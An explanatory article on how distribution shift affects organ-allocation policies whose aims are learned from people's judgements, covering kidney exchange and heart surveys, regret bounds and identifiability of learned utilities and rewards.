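# Distribution shift in allocation policies learned from human judgements

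## What is a policy learned from human judgements, and what can change around it?

A policy learned from human judgements is a rule for allocating a scarce good, with an aim derived from people's answers to questions. Donor organs are the best-studied good of this kind. Whoever writes the rule for them has to decide whether it should help the sickest first, gain the most years of life, give disadvantaged patients a fair chance, or combine these aims. Over the past decade, computer scientists have tried to learn the right combination from people's judgements instead of leaving it to a committee. They ask patients, doctors or members of the public to compare cases, work out from the answers how much weight each consideration should get, and use a computer to search for the rule that does best under those weights.

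Designers build a policy learned from human judgements using people's answers to questions about certain patients, and tune it on records from certain years. The policy then stays in use while the waiting list, the donors and the habits of hospitals change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was fitted to and those it operates in. Most of the evidence about its effects on learned policies comes from transplantation, because researchers there have repeatedly elicited people's judgements and the United States has adopted weights for allocating lungs that draw on such judgements.

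### How donor organs reach patients

In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025), the OPTN runs the national computer match between organs and patients and sets the allocation policies that hospitals follow. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the federal health department, oversees it. The separate Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) analyses the results for HRSA, the OPTN's committees and the public, and most of its data come from the OPTN. In 2022 surgeons performed over 42,000 transplants, and 103,327 people were still waiting.

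*Is it really a list?*, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that won the first contract to operate the OPTN in 1986, describes the waiting list as more a pool than a queue. Each time an organ becomes available, software does a "match run", which ranks the compatible patients afresh by medical urgency, time waited and other factors. The ranking for one donor can contain thousands of candidates, according to *Organ allocation* (2025) from LifeSource, one of the regional non-profits, called organ procurement organisations, that recover organs from donors. LifeSource's staff contact the transplant teams of the best-ranked patients, and each team accepts or declines on its patient's behalf. OPTN policy therefore sets the order of the offers, but doctors decide who receives the organ.

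Blood type limits who can appear in the ranking. Type O donors can give to anyone, type A and type B donors can give to their own type and to AB, and AB donors can give only to AB. Type O patients are the most disadvantaged, because they can take only O organs, which patients of every other type can also take.

### From judgement to outcome

The first step is elicitation, which usually involves asking people to compare two options. In decision-level elicitation, they judge which patient, or which patient trait, should have priority. In outcome-level elicitation, they judge which overall result of the system is better, for example more years of life gained per donor or fewer deaths on the waiting list.

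Analysts then fit a utility function to the answers. This is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means that people prefer the outcome. In the usual linear form, an outcome x is a list of measurements, one for each objective, and its utility is a weighted sum:

u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights w set how much each objective counts. Only their ratios matter, because doubling every weight leaves every comparison unchanged, so Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) scale the weights to add up to 1 in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. One reason they give for accepting such a simple form is that, if a utility function can take any shape that never decreases as an objective improves, finding the best outcome can take a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the number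 of objectives, which is too many to ask of a human participant.

Once designers adopt the fitted utility as the thing to maximise, it becomes the learned objective. They maximise it by choosing a policy, the rule that decides who receives each unit of the scarce good. Run under particular conditions, a policy π produces an overall outcome x(π). The feasible set P contains all the outcomes that some available policy could produce under those conditions, and optimisation is a search for the policy whose outcome has the highest utility in P. When a policy falls short of the best, the shortfall is its regret:

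regret(x) = max over x′ in P of (w·x′) − w·x

Suppose people put a weight of 0.7 on years of life gained and 0.3 on survival while waiting, with both measured from 0 to 1, and that three policies lead to the outcomes (0.6, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1). Their utilities are 0.57, 0.62 and 0.59, so a hospital system that runs the first policy has a regret of 0.05. If a change in donor supply then made (0.5, 0.9) unattainable but not the other two outcomes, the best available utility would be 0.59, and the regret of the first policy would fall to 0.02 even though people's values had not changed.

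In practice the answers never determine the weights exactly, but leave a set W of weight vectors consistent with them. Designers can guard against the worst case by computing the maximum regret, which is the largest regret the outcome could have under any w in W. Like ordinary regret, it is defined for one feasible set. Zilberstein and colleagues note that this set may change with the kind of policy on offer, the patient population, donor supply and clinical practice, and that a regret bound for one feasible set does not generally hold for another. Whether the weights still apply when the feasible set changes is a separate question.

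The last steps happen outside the computer. The policy ranks patients, hospitals respond to the offers, some patients receive organs and others do not, and the totals over a year make up the outcome x that the utility function evaluates.

### An early worked example: kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) covers the whole process, from surveying people's judgements to allocating kidneys with the resulting policy, though the allocation was only simulated. The surveys ran from autumn 2016 to summer 2017, and later researchers have changed the method a good deal, but the study is small enough for a reader to follow every step.

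A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing but incompatible living donor. It looks for swaps among these patient-donor pairs, in which each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient and each patient receives one. Surgeons operate on everyone in a swap at the same time so that no donor can back out once their patient has a kidney, which limits most swaps to between two and four pairs. A computer then picks a matching, which is a set of swaps that do not overlap. Often several matchings give the same number of transplants. For example, if one patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two type B patients each have a type A donor, only one of the type B patients can swap. Standard software chooses between such matchings arbitrarily, depending on how the program searches.

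To settle such ties on moral grounds, Freedman and colleagues first recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each named four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age as a proper consideration 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The next most common attribute was having dependents, with 18 mentions, and the researchers dropped it and everything less common. They concede that their instructions used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

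The three remaining attributes define eight fictional patients, each aged 30 or 70, drinking once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. In the simplest form of decision-level elicitation, a new group of 289 participants saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

The researchers fitted the 8,092 answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking contestants from the results of their contests. Each patient profile i has a score pᵢ, and the chance that a participant prefers i to j is

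P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young, healthy, light drinker had the highest score, 1.00. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer scored 0.24, a young heavy drinker without cancer 0.10, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. Scores of 1.00 and 0.24 imply that about 81 people in 100 would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn against inferring from them that saving the first patient matters four times as much.

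Their program first finds the largest number of patients that any matching can serve, then picks the matching with the highest total score among those that serve that many. They limited the scores to this role because no participant had compared two patients of one kind with three of another, so the participants' answers gave no basis for giving up a transplant to get a higher total score.

The researchers tested the effect of the scores in a simulator. Simulators in transplant research usually replay past patients and donors under a different policy to predict its results, but this one generated artificial patient-donor pairs to resemble the American exchange pool. Over 20 runs of five simulated years, the policies with and without scores each matched about 61.7% of pairs. Every profile fared about equally without scores, but with them the top profile found a kidney nearly twice as often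 as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among hard-to-match pairs, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Other pairs did well under both policies.

Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) changed very little, so in this setting the ranking of profiles mattered much more than the exact weights. This is probably partly because the scores were used to break ties. A policy that weighs years of life against deaths on the waiting list lacks that protection against changes in the weights.

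Freedman and colleagues advised against using their numbers in a real exchange because neither the participants nor the crude attributes were adequate for that. They still expected the general pattern to hold in a real pool, whose patients would surely differ from the simulated ones, because they saw no obvious reason why it would not. They did not test this prediction about distribution shift. It seems sound for the direction of the effect but less so for the size, which must depend on how many hard-to-match pairs the pool contains.

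In March 2023 the United States began ranking lung candidates by a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of patient attributes. In their work on heart allocation, Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking people about patients confuses the means of allocation with its ends, so they ask about outcomes instead.

### What can change

**Population.** A population shift is a change in who needs the good. The number of people waiting for an organ rose from 103,327 in 2022 to more than 109,000 by July 2026, according to WOWO's *Federal Regulators Target Organ Donation Groups, Threaten Decertification for Lowest Performers*. A longer list alone lowers everyone's chance of getting an organ, but the mix of patients matters more to a learned policy. If the share of type O patients in a kidney exchange rose, the profile scores would determine the outcome for more people than the simulation suggested.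 The judgements and the fitted utility would be unchanged, but the same π would no longer produce the same x(π), and some other policy may now be the best in the feasible set.

**Supply.** A supply shift is a change in how much of the good there is and of what kind. In August 2026 the federal health department moved to decertify Network for Hope, an organ procurement organisation, over patient safety failures. Mukherjee (2026) reported in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures* that this could disrupt donation in Kentucky, Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia. The organisations' own trade association also estimates, according to WOWO, that nearly 42% of the 55 organ procurement organisations could land in the lowest performance tier and face automatic decertification. These are forecasts, and donation may recover quickly under new management. A fall in donation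 would again break the link between policy and outcome, because some outcomes that designers had counted on would no longer be feasible.

**Practice.** A practice shift is a change in how professionals behave. Procurement staff sometimes allocate organs out of sequence, departing from the order of the match run, and critics worry that some organisations pass over sicker patients or particular hospitals. It is hard to establish how common this is. HRSA's *Update on the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR)* (2026) records that when the agency asked for comments on the registry in July 2025, respondents pointed to gaps in the national data on this practice. In these cases the policy ranks patients as its designers intended, but the organ goes to someone else. Sometimes the policy itself causes the shift, because people respond to its rules, for instance by declining offers they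 used to accept. A practice or population shift caused this way is an induced shift.

**Judgements.** People may also come to want something different, though direct evidence of lasting change is harder to find than evidence of wavering. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) put the same kidney dilemmas to the same participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Nothing relevant had happened between sessions, so the result shows that answers are unstable but is little evidence about whether values drift over years. Either problem can leave the utility function a poor match for what people want, and a program that optimises an outdated utility function will still report that it has found the best policy.

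Machine learning has its own names for such changes. Let z be the input to a model and y the right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs p(z) while the relation p(y | z) stays the same, and concept shift as a change in p(y | z) while p(z) stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that sets the signals at a junction from the number of vehicles in each lane. Covariate shift occurs if traffic grows and the lanes fill in unfamiliar patterns. Concept shift occurs if a familiar pattern of vehicles now leads to quite different traffic a minute later.

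Changes in who is waiting or who donates look like covariate shift, provided that each kind of patient still fares as before with each kind of organ. Changes in judgements are concept shift, because the right answer for the same two patients is now different. A practice shift is usually concept shift too, because a patient in tenth place on a match run now has a different chance of a transplant than before.

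### Why allocation is not ordinary prediction

The statistical terms come from problems in which each case is independent of the others. For example, a program's reading of one patient's X-ray does not affect the next patient's condition. In allocation, cases do affect each other, because an organ given to one person cannot go to another.

In an example from Freedman and colleagues with four patient-donor pairs, the patients' ages and drinking habits cannot affect who gets a kidney. An AB patient has a type O donor, whose kidney could go to either of two type O patients. One of them has a type A donor and the other a type AB donor. The fourth pair is a type A patient with an AB donor. The type O kidney must go to the O patient with the type A donor, because that donor can then give to the type A patient, whose AB donor can give to the AB patient, and three people receive transplants. If the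 kidney went to the other O patient, only two people would receive transplants.

If the type A patient and their donor leave the pool, either O patient can swap with the AB patient, judging by blood type alone. Either swap results in two transplants, so the profile scores break the tie. If the O patient with the AB donor has the higher score, they go from no chance of a transplant to a good one, even though their own age, health and donor have not changed.

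Covariate shift in the pool can therefore be concept shift for the individual, because the same patient, with the same score under the same policy, can get a different result. Testing a policy on one patient at a time, as one would test an X-ray program, would miss this. The policy also partly determines the pool it operates on next. Freedman and colleagues point out that the pairs matched in one round affect which profiles remain for later rounds, so two policies that each serve the most patients possible today may not serve equal numbers over five years. In their simulation the totals were about the same, but different people were left waiting. Low-scoring type O patients went unmatched more often, and each day's matching began with whoever remained.

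## When does a learned utility still hold in a changed situation?

A regret bound no longer applies when the feasible set changes, so designers who expect change have to reuse something else from the old situation. Zilberstein and colleagues reuse the weights, arguing that a close estimate of what people value stays close whatever the options are. This is correct for a linear utility, and a short calculation shows how much it guarantees.

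### Low regret under the old conditions

Suppose that people's true weights are 0.6 on years of life gained and 0.4 on survival while waiting, and that the elicitation produced 0.7 and 0.3. Under the old conditions, the two available policies have outcomes (0.9, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.8). Then donor supply changes, and the available outcomes become (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7).

| Conditions | Outcome | True utility | Learned utility |
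|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Old | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| New | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| New | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Under the old conditions, (0.9, 0.5) scores highest with both sets of weights, so using the learned weights causes no regret. Under the new conditions, (0.8, 0.3) scores highest with the learned weights, by 0.02, but people prefer (0.6, 0.7). The regret is 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04.

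Nobody could have noticed the error from the old options, because anyone who puts more than 0.375 of the weight on years of life prefers (0.9, 0.5). Even a system with weights of (1, 0), which ignores deaths on the waiting list, would have had no regret on them. In a later choice between (0.8, 0) and (0.7, 0.9), that system would give up 0.9 of survival for an extra 0.1 of life years, at a regret of 0.30. For the new options in the table, the preference switches at a weight of about 0.667 on years of life, which falls between the true weight and the learned one.

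Regret determines the weights if the set of options is rich enough. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for the set of all outcomes of length 1 (the squares of their scaled measurements add up to 1), including those no hospital system could reach. If the weights also have length 1, the best outcome in this set has the same proportions as the true weights, and the regret from choosing by the wrong weights is exactly half the squared distance between them and the true ones. A maximum regret of 0.00125 over this set therefore means that the weights are within 0.05 of the truth. The same regret over two or three real policies could be compatible with almost any weights.

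### How much regret an error in the weights can cause

Let w be the true weights and v the learned ones, and suppose that they are at most ε apart, measuring distance in the ordinary way as the square root of the summed squared differences. In the new feasible set, let x be the outcome that people would rank highest and y the outcome with the highest learned utility, which is the one the designers will choose. The regret of y is

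w·x − w·y = v·(x − y) + (w − v)·(x − y)

The term v·(x − y) cannot be positive, because no available outcome has a higher learned utility than y. The term (w − v)·(x − y) is at most the length of w − v times the length of x − y, by a standard result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It follows that

regret(y) ≤ ε × (distance between x and y)

In the example, each learned weight is off by 0.1, so ε is √0.02, or about 0.141. The outcomes (0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.3) are √0.20 apart, or about 0.447. The bound on regret is 0.063, and the actual regret is 0.04.

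The derivation does not depend on how the feasible set came about, so the bound still applies after any shift in population, supply or practice that does not change people's values. It assumes that designers search again for the best policy after the change. A policy kept from before the change may no longer produce the outcome y, in which case the bound does not apply. If a new search falls short of the highest learned utility, the shortfall adds to the regret.

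For heart allocation, the bound is tight enough to be useful. Zilberstein and colleagues used an algorithm that guarantees weights within 0.05 of a participant's true weights when the weights have length 1. For weights that add up to 1 across six objectives, the guarantee loosens to 0.05 × √6, or about 0.12. On the scales they give, the simulated outcomes of the current US policy and their optimised policy are about 0.37 apart. Errors in the weights could therefore change the difference in utility between the two policies by at most about 0.05. The reported difference is 0.13 in favour of the optimised policy, so it would still rank higher if the participants' utilities are linear and their answers were consistent.

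### When people's values are not linear

Fitting a utility to people's answers gives no information about its shape outside the range the questions covered. Suppose people care more about a disadvantaged group's transplant rate when it is low, so their utility rises with a slope of 3 below 50% and 0.5 above it. Under the old conditions, neither the actual rate nor the rates in the questions fell below 50%, and the analysts recovered the slope of 0.5 exactly. A change in supply then makes available a policy that cuts the rate from 55% to 40% and gains 0.1 of utility elsewhere. Under the fitted utility the cut loses only 0.075, so the policy looks like an improvement, but the true loss is 0.325.

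learned cost = 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075

true cost = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.325

According to the learned line, the trade is worth making because 0.1 is more than 0.075, but people lose 0.225 from it. The learned slope had no error anywhere in the range the questions covered, so an analyst who trusted the bound would have expected no regret.

For a curved utility, the learned function has to be close to the true one over the region where the new outcomes lie. If it is within η of the true utility for every outcome in the new feasible set, the regret is at most 2η, because designers can overrate the outcome they choose by at most η and underrate the best one by at most η. If the utility is linear, a small error in the weights is enough to ensure this everywhere, but for a curved utility analysts need evidence from the region itself. In the example, the gap between the line and the curve grows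 by 0.25 from 55% to 40%. Adding a constant to a utility changes no choices, so analysts can shift the line until it is off by at most 0.125 in either direction. This gives an η of 0.125, and the resulting bound of 0.25 covers the loss.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the linear utility by asking each of their 26 participants 10 more random questions. The fitted weights agreed with 80% of the answers that expressed a preference. Allowing a margin of 0.1 in utility raised agreement to 93.6%, so most disagreements were over close calls. The remaining 6% contradicted the fitted utility by more than 0.1. If the fitted weights are within 0.05 of the truth, a participant with a linear utility who answers consistently cannot contradict the fitted utility by more than about 0.07. In that case, some participants must have answered inconsistently or held values that are not linear, and the test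 cannot show which.

They also gave language models the written explanations from 13 participants, in case these revealed a more complicated pattern. The best model predicted 79.2% of the answers, while the linear weights predicted 82.3%. This supports the straight line within the range of the questions. That range was wide: transplant rates for disadvantaged groups, for instance, ran from 20% to 80%, so it would have included a kink at 50%. Asking about a wider range than current policies produce is probably the easiest way to protect against the failure in the example.

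Another option is to fit a curved utility from the start. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) covers this only for a single attribute, and heart allocation has six objectives.

### What else has to stay the same

The bound also assumes that the objectives on the list are still the ones that matter. Any objective left off the list has a weight of zero, even if people care about it. The heart study simulated only adult patients, and none of its six objectives concerns children. If designers used its weights for a population that included children, the policy would count the years a child gained but give the child no priority for being a child.

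A listed objective can also stop reflecting what people cared about. One of the six objectives is the average distance a heart travels, which matters partly because a heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so a long journey risks damaging it. If hospitals found a way to keep hearts healthy for longer, each mile would carry less risk, but the learned weight on distance would stay the same.

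Scales are easier to overlook because they look like a technicality. The participants' average weight on life years gained per donor was 0.37 on a scale from 5 to 22 years, so each extra year is worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022. If analysts later decided that 5 to 15 years was a more realistic range and kept the weight of 0.37, each year would be worth 0.037. Life years would then count 1.7 times as much against everything else, even though participants' preferences had not changed. The current policy's simulated result, 4.53 years, already lies just below the bottom of the scale, where participants saw no examples. Changing a definition can also change what a weight applies to. The heart study counts patients as socio-economically disadvantaged if their community scores 80 or more on an index of distress, so with a different cut-off the old weight would apply to a different group of people.

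Finally, the guarantee assumes consistent answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method* assumes that each person has one true utility function and answers without error. But Boerstler and colleagues' participants did not always give the same answer to the same dilemma. When Zilberstein and colleagues simulated people who misjudge utility by up to 0.1, their algorithm's error rose from its target of 0.05 to as much as 0.35. An error of 0.35 would make the bound on regret seven times looser. Efficient questioning makes this problem worse, because the most informative question is usually one where the current estimate rates both options equally, and people are most likely to make mistakes when two options are nearly tied.

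### Why several utilities can fit the same choices

Even with perfect answers and the right objectives, past choices may not determine the utility. The weights behind a set of choices are often not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish between predicting people's answers to further questions of the same sort and recovering the weights. If people answer without error, the number of comparisons needed for prediction grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. Even then, recovering the weights can be infeasible for many ways of drawing the questions. In the two-objective example, if a thousand people compared (0.9, 0.5) with (0.4, 0.8) and all chose the first, any weight on life years from 0.375 to 1 would predict all their answers.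 So accuracy on the usual sort of question is little evidence that the weights will work for unusual ones, which a distribution shift tends to produce.

Ge and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the weights efficiently if they choose the questions themselves, even when people make errors. In the example, a question that offers a gain of 1 in life years for a loss of t in survival separates people whose weight on life years is above t/(1 + t) from those whose weight is below it. A researcher who picks t well can halve the remaining interval with each answer, so five answers narrow the interval 0.375–1 to a width of 0.02.

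Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat the problem more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an objective from people's behaviour or comparisons. The objective is expressed as a reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, which gives a number to each step from one state of the world to the next. Skalse and colleagues group together reward functions that fit the same data, however much of it there is. If every function in a group leads to the same policy, the ambiguity does no harm, and in a fixed environment this is true for most kinds of data. The ambiguity becomes a problem when analysts learn the reward in one environment and use it in another.

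Suppose analysts infer from surgeons' decisions how much the surgeons value a kind of transplant that succeeds half the time. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure give the transplant an expected value of 0.5, but so do perverse rewards of 0.2 for success and 0.8 for failure. While the success rate stays at 50%, both reward functions justify the same decisions, so the analysts cannot tell from the decisions which one is right. If a new drug raises the success rate to 90%, the expected value rises to 0.9 under the first function but falls to 0.26 under the perverse one.

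Skalse and colleagues consider decisions whose consequences differ between the two environments. They prove that, for any value assigned to such a decision in the new environment, some reward function produces that value and still fits the old data perfectly. The result applies to records of decisions and to anything else that analysts could compute from the expected values of actions. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and the action taken, and not on the state that follows.

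In practice analysts rule out perverse functions by assumption. The usual requirement that no weight in a linear utility is negative rules out some of them. Better data can also help, since people's answers when comparing a successful transplant with a failed one would rule out the perverse function. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare every possible pair of partial histories, and are more likely to err when the two are close in value, the comparisons determine the reward for every step that is possible in that environment. The comparisons don't determine the reward for impossible steps, and a shift may make some of these possible. All these results assume unlimited data and people who err exactly as the model supposes, and Skalse and colleagues accept that real people are unlikely to do so.

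The model of the world that designers use to search for a policy can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) fitted simplified models of an artificial environment so that the resulting policies would score as well as possible under one set of weights. Two of these models scored 51, but when the weights changed, one scored about 15 and the other about 40. A model fitted to predict events as accurately as possible did much better in this environment when the weights varied, but did badly in a simulator of cancer treatment, so predictive accuracy alone does not solve the problem. If designers revise the weights after consulting people again, a simulator tuned to the old weights may not suit the new ones.

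### Experiments on carrying learned objectives over

*Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) tests whether weights learned in one setting work in another. Its programs classify people instead of allocating goods to them, for example by predicting from census-style records whether someone has a high income. The objective is again a weighted sum, this time of accuracy and several measures of equal treatment between racial groups. These include demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives favourable predictions, and equal opportunity, which makes the same comparison among only the people who actually qualify.

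The method computes the results of an expert's decisions on 12 measures. It then builds its own classifier, finds the weights that best separate the expert's results from the classifier's, and builds a new classifier that does as well as possible under those weights. It repeats this until the two sets of results are nearly the same, then uses the final weights to search for the best classifier in the new setting.

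In the first test of transfer, Blandin and Kash learned weights from an expert's decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to build classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. They compared these classifiers with a program that copied the expert's Massachusetts decisions, and measured both against an expert trained on Mississippi data. The classifiers came closer to the Mississippi expert than the copy did on most measures, most clearly when the expert put fairness above accuracy. For two of the four experts, they did slightly worse than the copy on whether predictions were equally reliable for both groups, which the method cannot represent directly.

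In a harder test, weights learned from income data were applied to a dataset on house values in Boston districts, with no expert decisions from the new domain. For the two experts that pursued a single fairness measure, the results were very close to those of experts trained on the Boston data, and for the other two they were decent. A program that only imitates decisions about people's incomes cannot be applied to houses.

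These results are encouraging for the method, but the experts were algorithms, each built to pursue the same fairness goal in both domains. The experiments therefore show that a program can recover a fixed objective and reuse it, but not whether people who want a certain balance between accuracy and fairness in one domain would want the same balance in another. Nothing was scarce, either, so the knock-on effects that complicate organ allocation could not arise. Blandin and Kash also chose their 12 measures by trying several combinations and keeping the most reliable, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. They list identifiability as a limitation.

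More recent work tackles identifiability by observing the expert under several conditions. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed theoretically that observing two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can be enough for the learned reward to carry over to any environment. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the original environment.

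Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which environments to observe an expert in. They tested methods in small artificial worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, drawn from one or more of 10 training environments. For the methods that learned a reward, the researchers worked out the best policy for that reward in each of 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the worst loss. The training environments all differed to a similar degree in one version of the test, while in the other some were near-duplicates and some were unlike the rest.

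| How the method learned | Worst loss (×100), evenly varied environments | Worst loss (×100), unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy of the expert's behaviour in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from all environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from environments chosen for what they would reveal | 2.93 | 13.63 |

A reward learned in a single environment did worse than a policy that simply copied the expert's behaviour. A learned objective is therefore more portable than a policy only when the data come from varied enough conditions. When the environments varied evenly, variety accounted for nearly all of the improvement and choosing them carefully added little, but careful choice mattered a good deal when they varied unevenly. The simulated experts followed their reward function apart from a known amount of randomness,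 so results from real people would probably be less tidy.

Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has a part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and a part that does not. The second part comes from features of the reward that none of the training environments could reveal, and only a different choice of environments can reduce it. An analyst who asks only about transplant rates above 50% faces this second kind of loss, and more questions of the same kind would not reduce it.

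In a further test with 100 random mazes, the environments that the method chose most often included many where the expert could not reach any goal. These were informative because an expert with no goal within reach wanders evenly, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same. Zilberstein and colleagues' questions about hypothetical outcomes, including ones that no current policy could produce, have a similar advantage. The answers can reveal preferences that would never affect a choice among the options available today.

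## Should people be asked about patients or about outcomes?

People are rarely asked about whole outcomes in organ allocation. Freedman and colleagues' participants compared patients, and the OPTN asked people to compare patient traits when it set out to design scores for lungs and hearts. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. The ends are the results people want from the system over a year, such as longer lives, fewer deaths on the waiting list and fair access for patients who are hard to match. Ranking one patient above another is a means to those ends. They argue that people can judge which results they want but can't work out in their heads which ranking of patients would produce them, whereas a computer can.

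Dickerson and Sandholm drew the same distinction for kidney exchange in 2015, though they applied it to optimising policies, not to questioning people. It matters for distribution shift because the best way to achieve an outcome depends on conditions. A judgement about outcomes may last longer than a judgement about patients, which may include a guess about today's waiting list and donors and would then go out of date when these change.

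### Why the right priority depends on supply

*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two patients, one of blood type AB and one of type O. A type O heart arrives. Either patient could take it, and the AB patient would benefit slightly more, so a policy that considers only the present gives it to the AB patient. The next heart is type A, which the O patient cannot take, so it goes to waste and the total benefit is 10. If the O patient had received the first heart and the AB patient the second, the total would have been 19.

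The right choice depends on which hearts arrive next. Suppose that no second type O heart will come in time, and let p be the chance that a heart that suits only the AB patient arrives. The AB patient would gain 10 from either heart, and the O patient would gain g from the type O heart.

expected total if the AB patient gets the first heart = 10

expected total if the O patient gets the first heart = g + 10p

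A score that starts from each patient's own benefit should therefore add a bonus of 10p for the O patient, which is 8 if p is 0.8. Suppose that a survey about patients happens to produce a bonus of 8, and that donation then falls among people of other blood types, so that p drops to 0.3. An O patient who would gain 4 still scores 12 and outranks the AB patient, but the expected total from this choice is now 4 + 3 = 7, compared with 10 from giving the heart to the AB patient. If the designers had asked about outcomes and learned that people wanted the largest total benefit, they would keep that aim, recalculate the bonus as 3 and give the heart to the AB patient.

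The advantage depends on the recalculation, because designers who still believe that p is 0.8 will make the same mistake whether people judged patients or outcomes. Outcome-level elicitation therefore moves the risk of going out of date from the judgements to the model of supply, which designers can at least check against records.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The OPTN's surveys use the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty published in 1977 for turning judgements of relative importance into weights. Participants see two traits at a time and say which matters more and by how much. Suppose someone thinks urgency is three times as important as blood type, and blood type is twice as important as distance. To be consistent, they must also think urgency is six times as important as distance. The weights are then 6, 2 and 1 divided by their sum, or 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

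If the person answers "four times" to the last question, the answers conflict. A common remedy is to take, for each trait, the cube root of the product of its three ratios, counting 1 for the trait against itself:

urgency: ∛(1 × 3 × 4) = 2.29

blood type: ∛(⅓ × 1 × 2) = 0.87

distance: ∛(¼ × ½ × 1) = 0.50

Dividing by the total gives weights of about 0.63, 0.24 and 0.14.

*Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports the results of the heart survey, which the OPTN ran from January to March 2024. The survey received 702 responses, 396 from staff at transplant hospitals and 138 from patients or caregivers. The overall weights adjust for the mix of respondents.

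| Type of candidate | Overall weight | Patients and caregivers | Transplant hospital staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly medically urgent | 37.4% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| Child | 23.7% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| Prior living donor | 14.1% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Biologically difficult to match | 10.8% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Good outcomes after transplant | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Has waited a long time | 4.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
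| Very nearby | 3.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

All five groups of respondents ranked the traits in the same order, so a different mix of these groups would have changed little. In the OPTN's liver survey, however, patients and professionals disagreed.

The survey asked people to compare two traits "if all else is considered equal". *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as often clinically unsound, because the traits tend to occur together. For example, patients who are hard to match also wait longer, so a participant who gives points for a long wait may have these patients in mind and count the same disadvantage twice. If a new treatment allowed these patients to accept more hearts, a long wait would no longer be a sign that someone is biologically hard to match,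 and the points for waiting would go to people who had waited for other reasons.

Asking people to compare patients who differ in only one trait matches the quantity that designers need, because a weight in a linear score is the effect of one trait while the others stay fixed. But participants have rarely met such patients, so they have to imagine them.

Another approach is to infer the weights from the rules already in force. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* did this for lungs by fitting composite scores that imitate how the old policy ranked candidates. The main use of the fitted weights was to show how much each of four traits counted in practice, so that people could compare this with how much they thought it should count. They are limited as a source of new weights because traits left out of the old rules, such as a candidate's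 height, get no weight. They also depend on the assumptions about supply built into the old rules.

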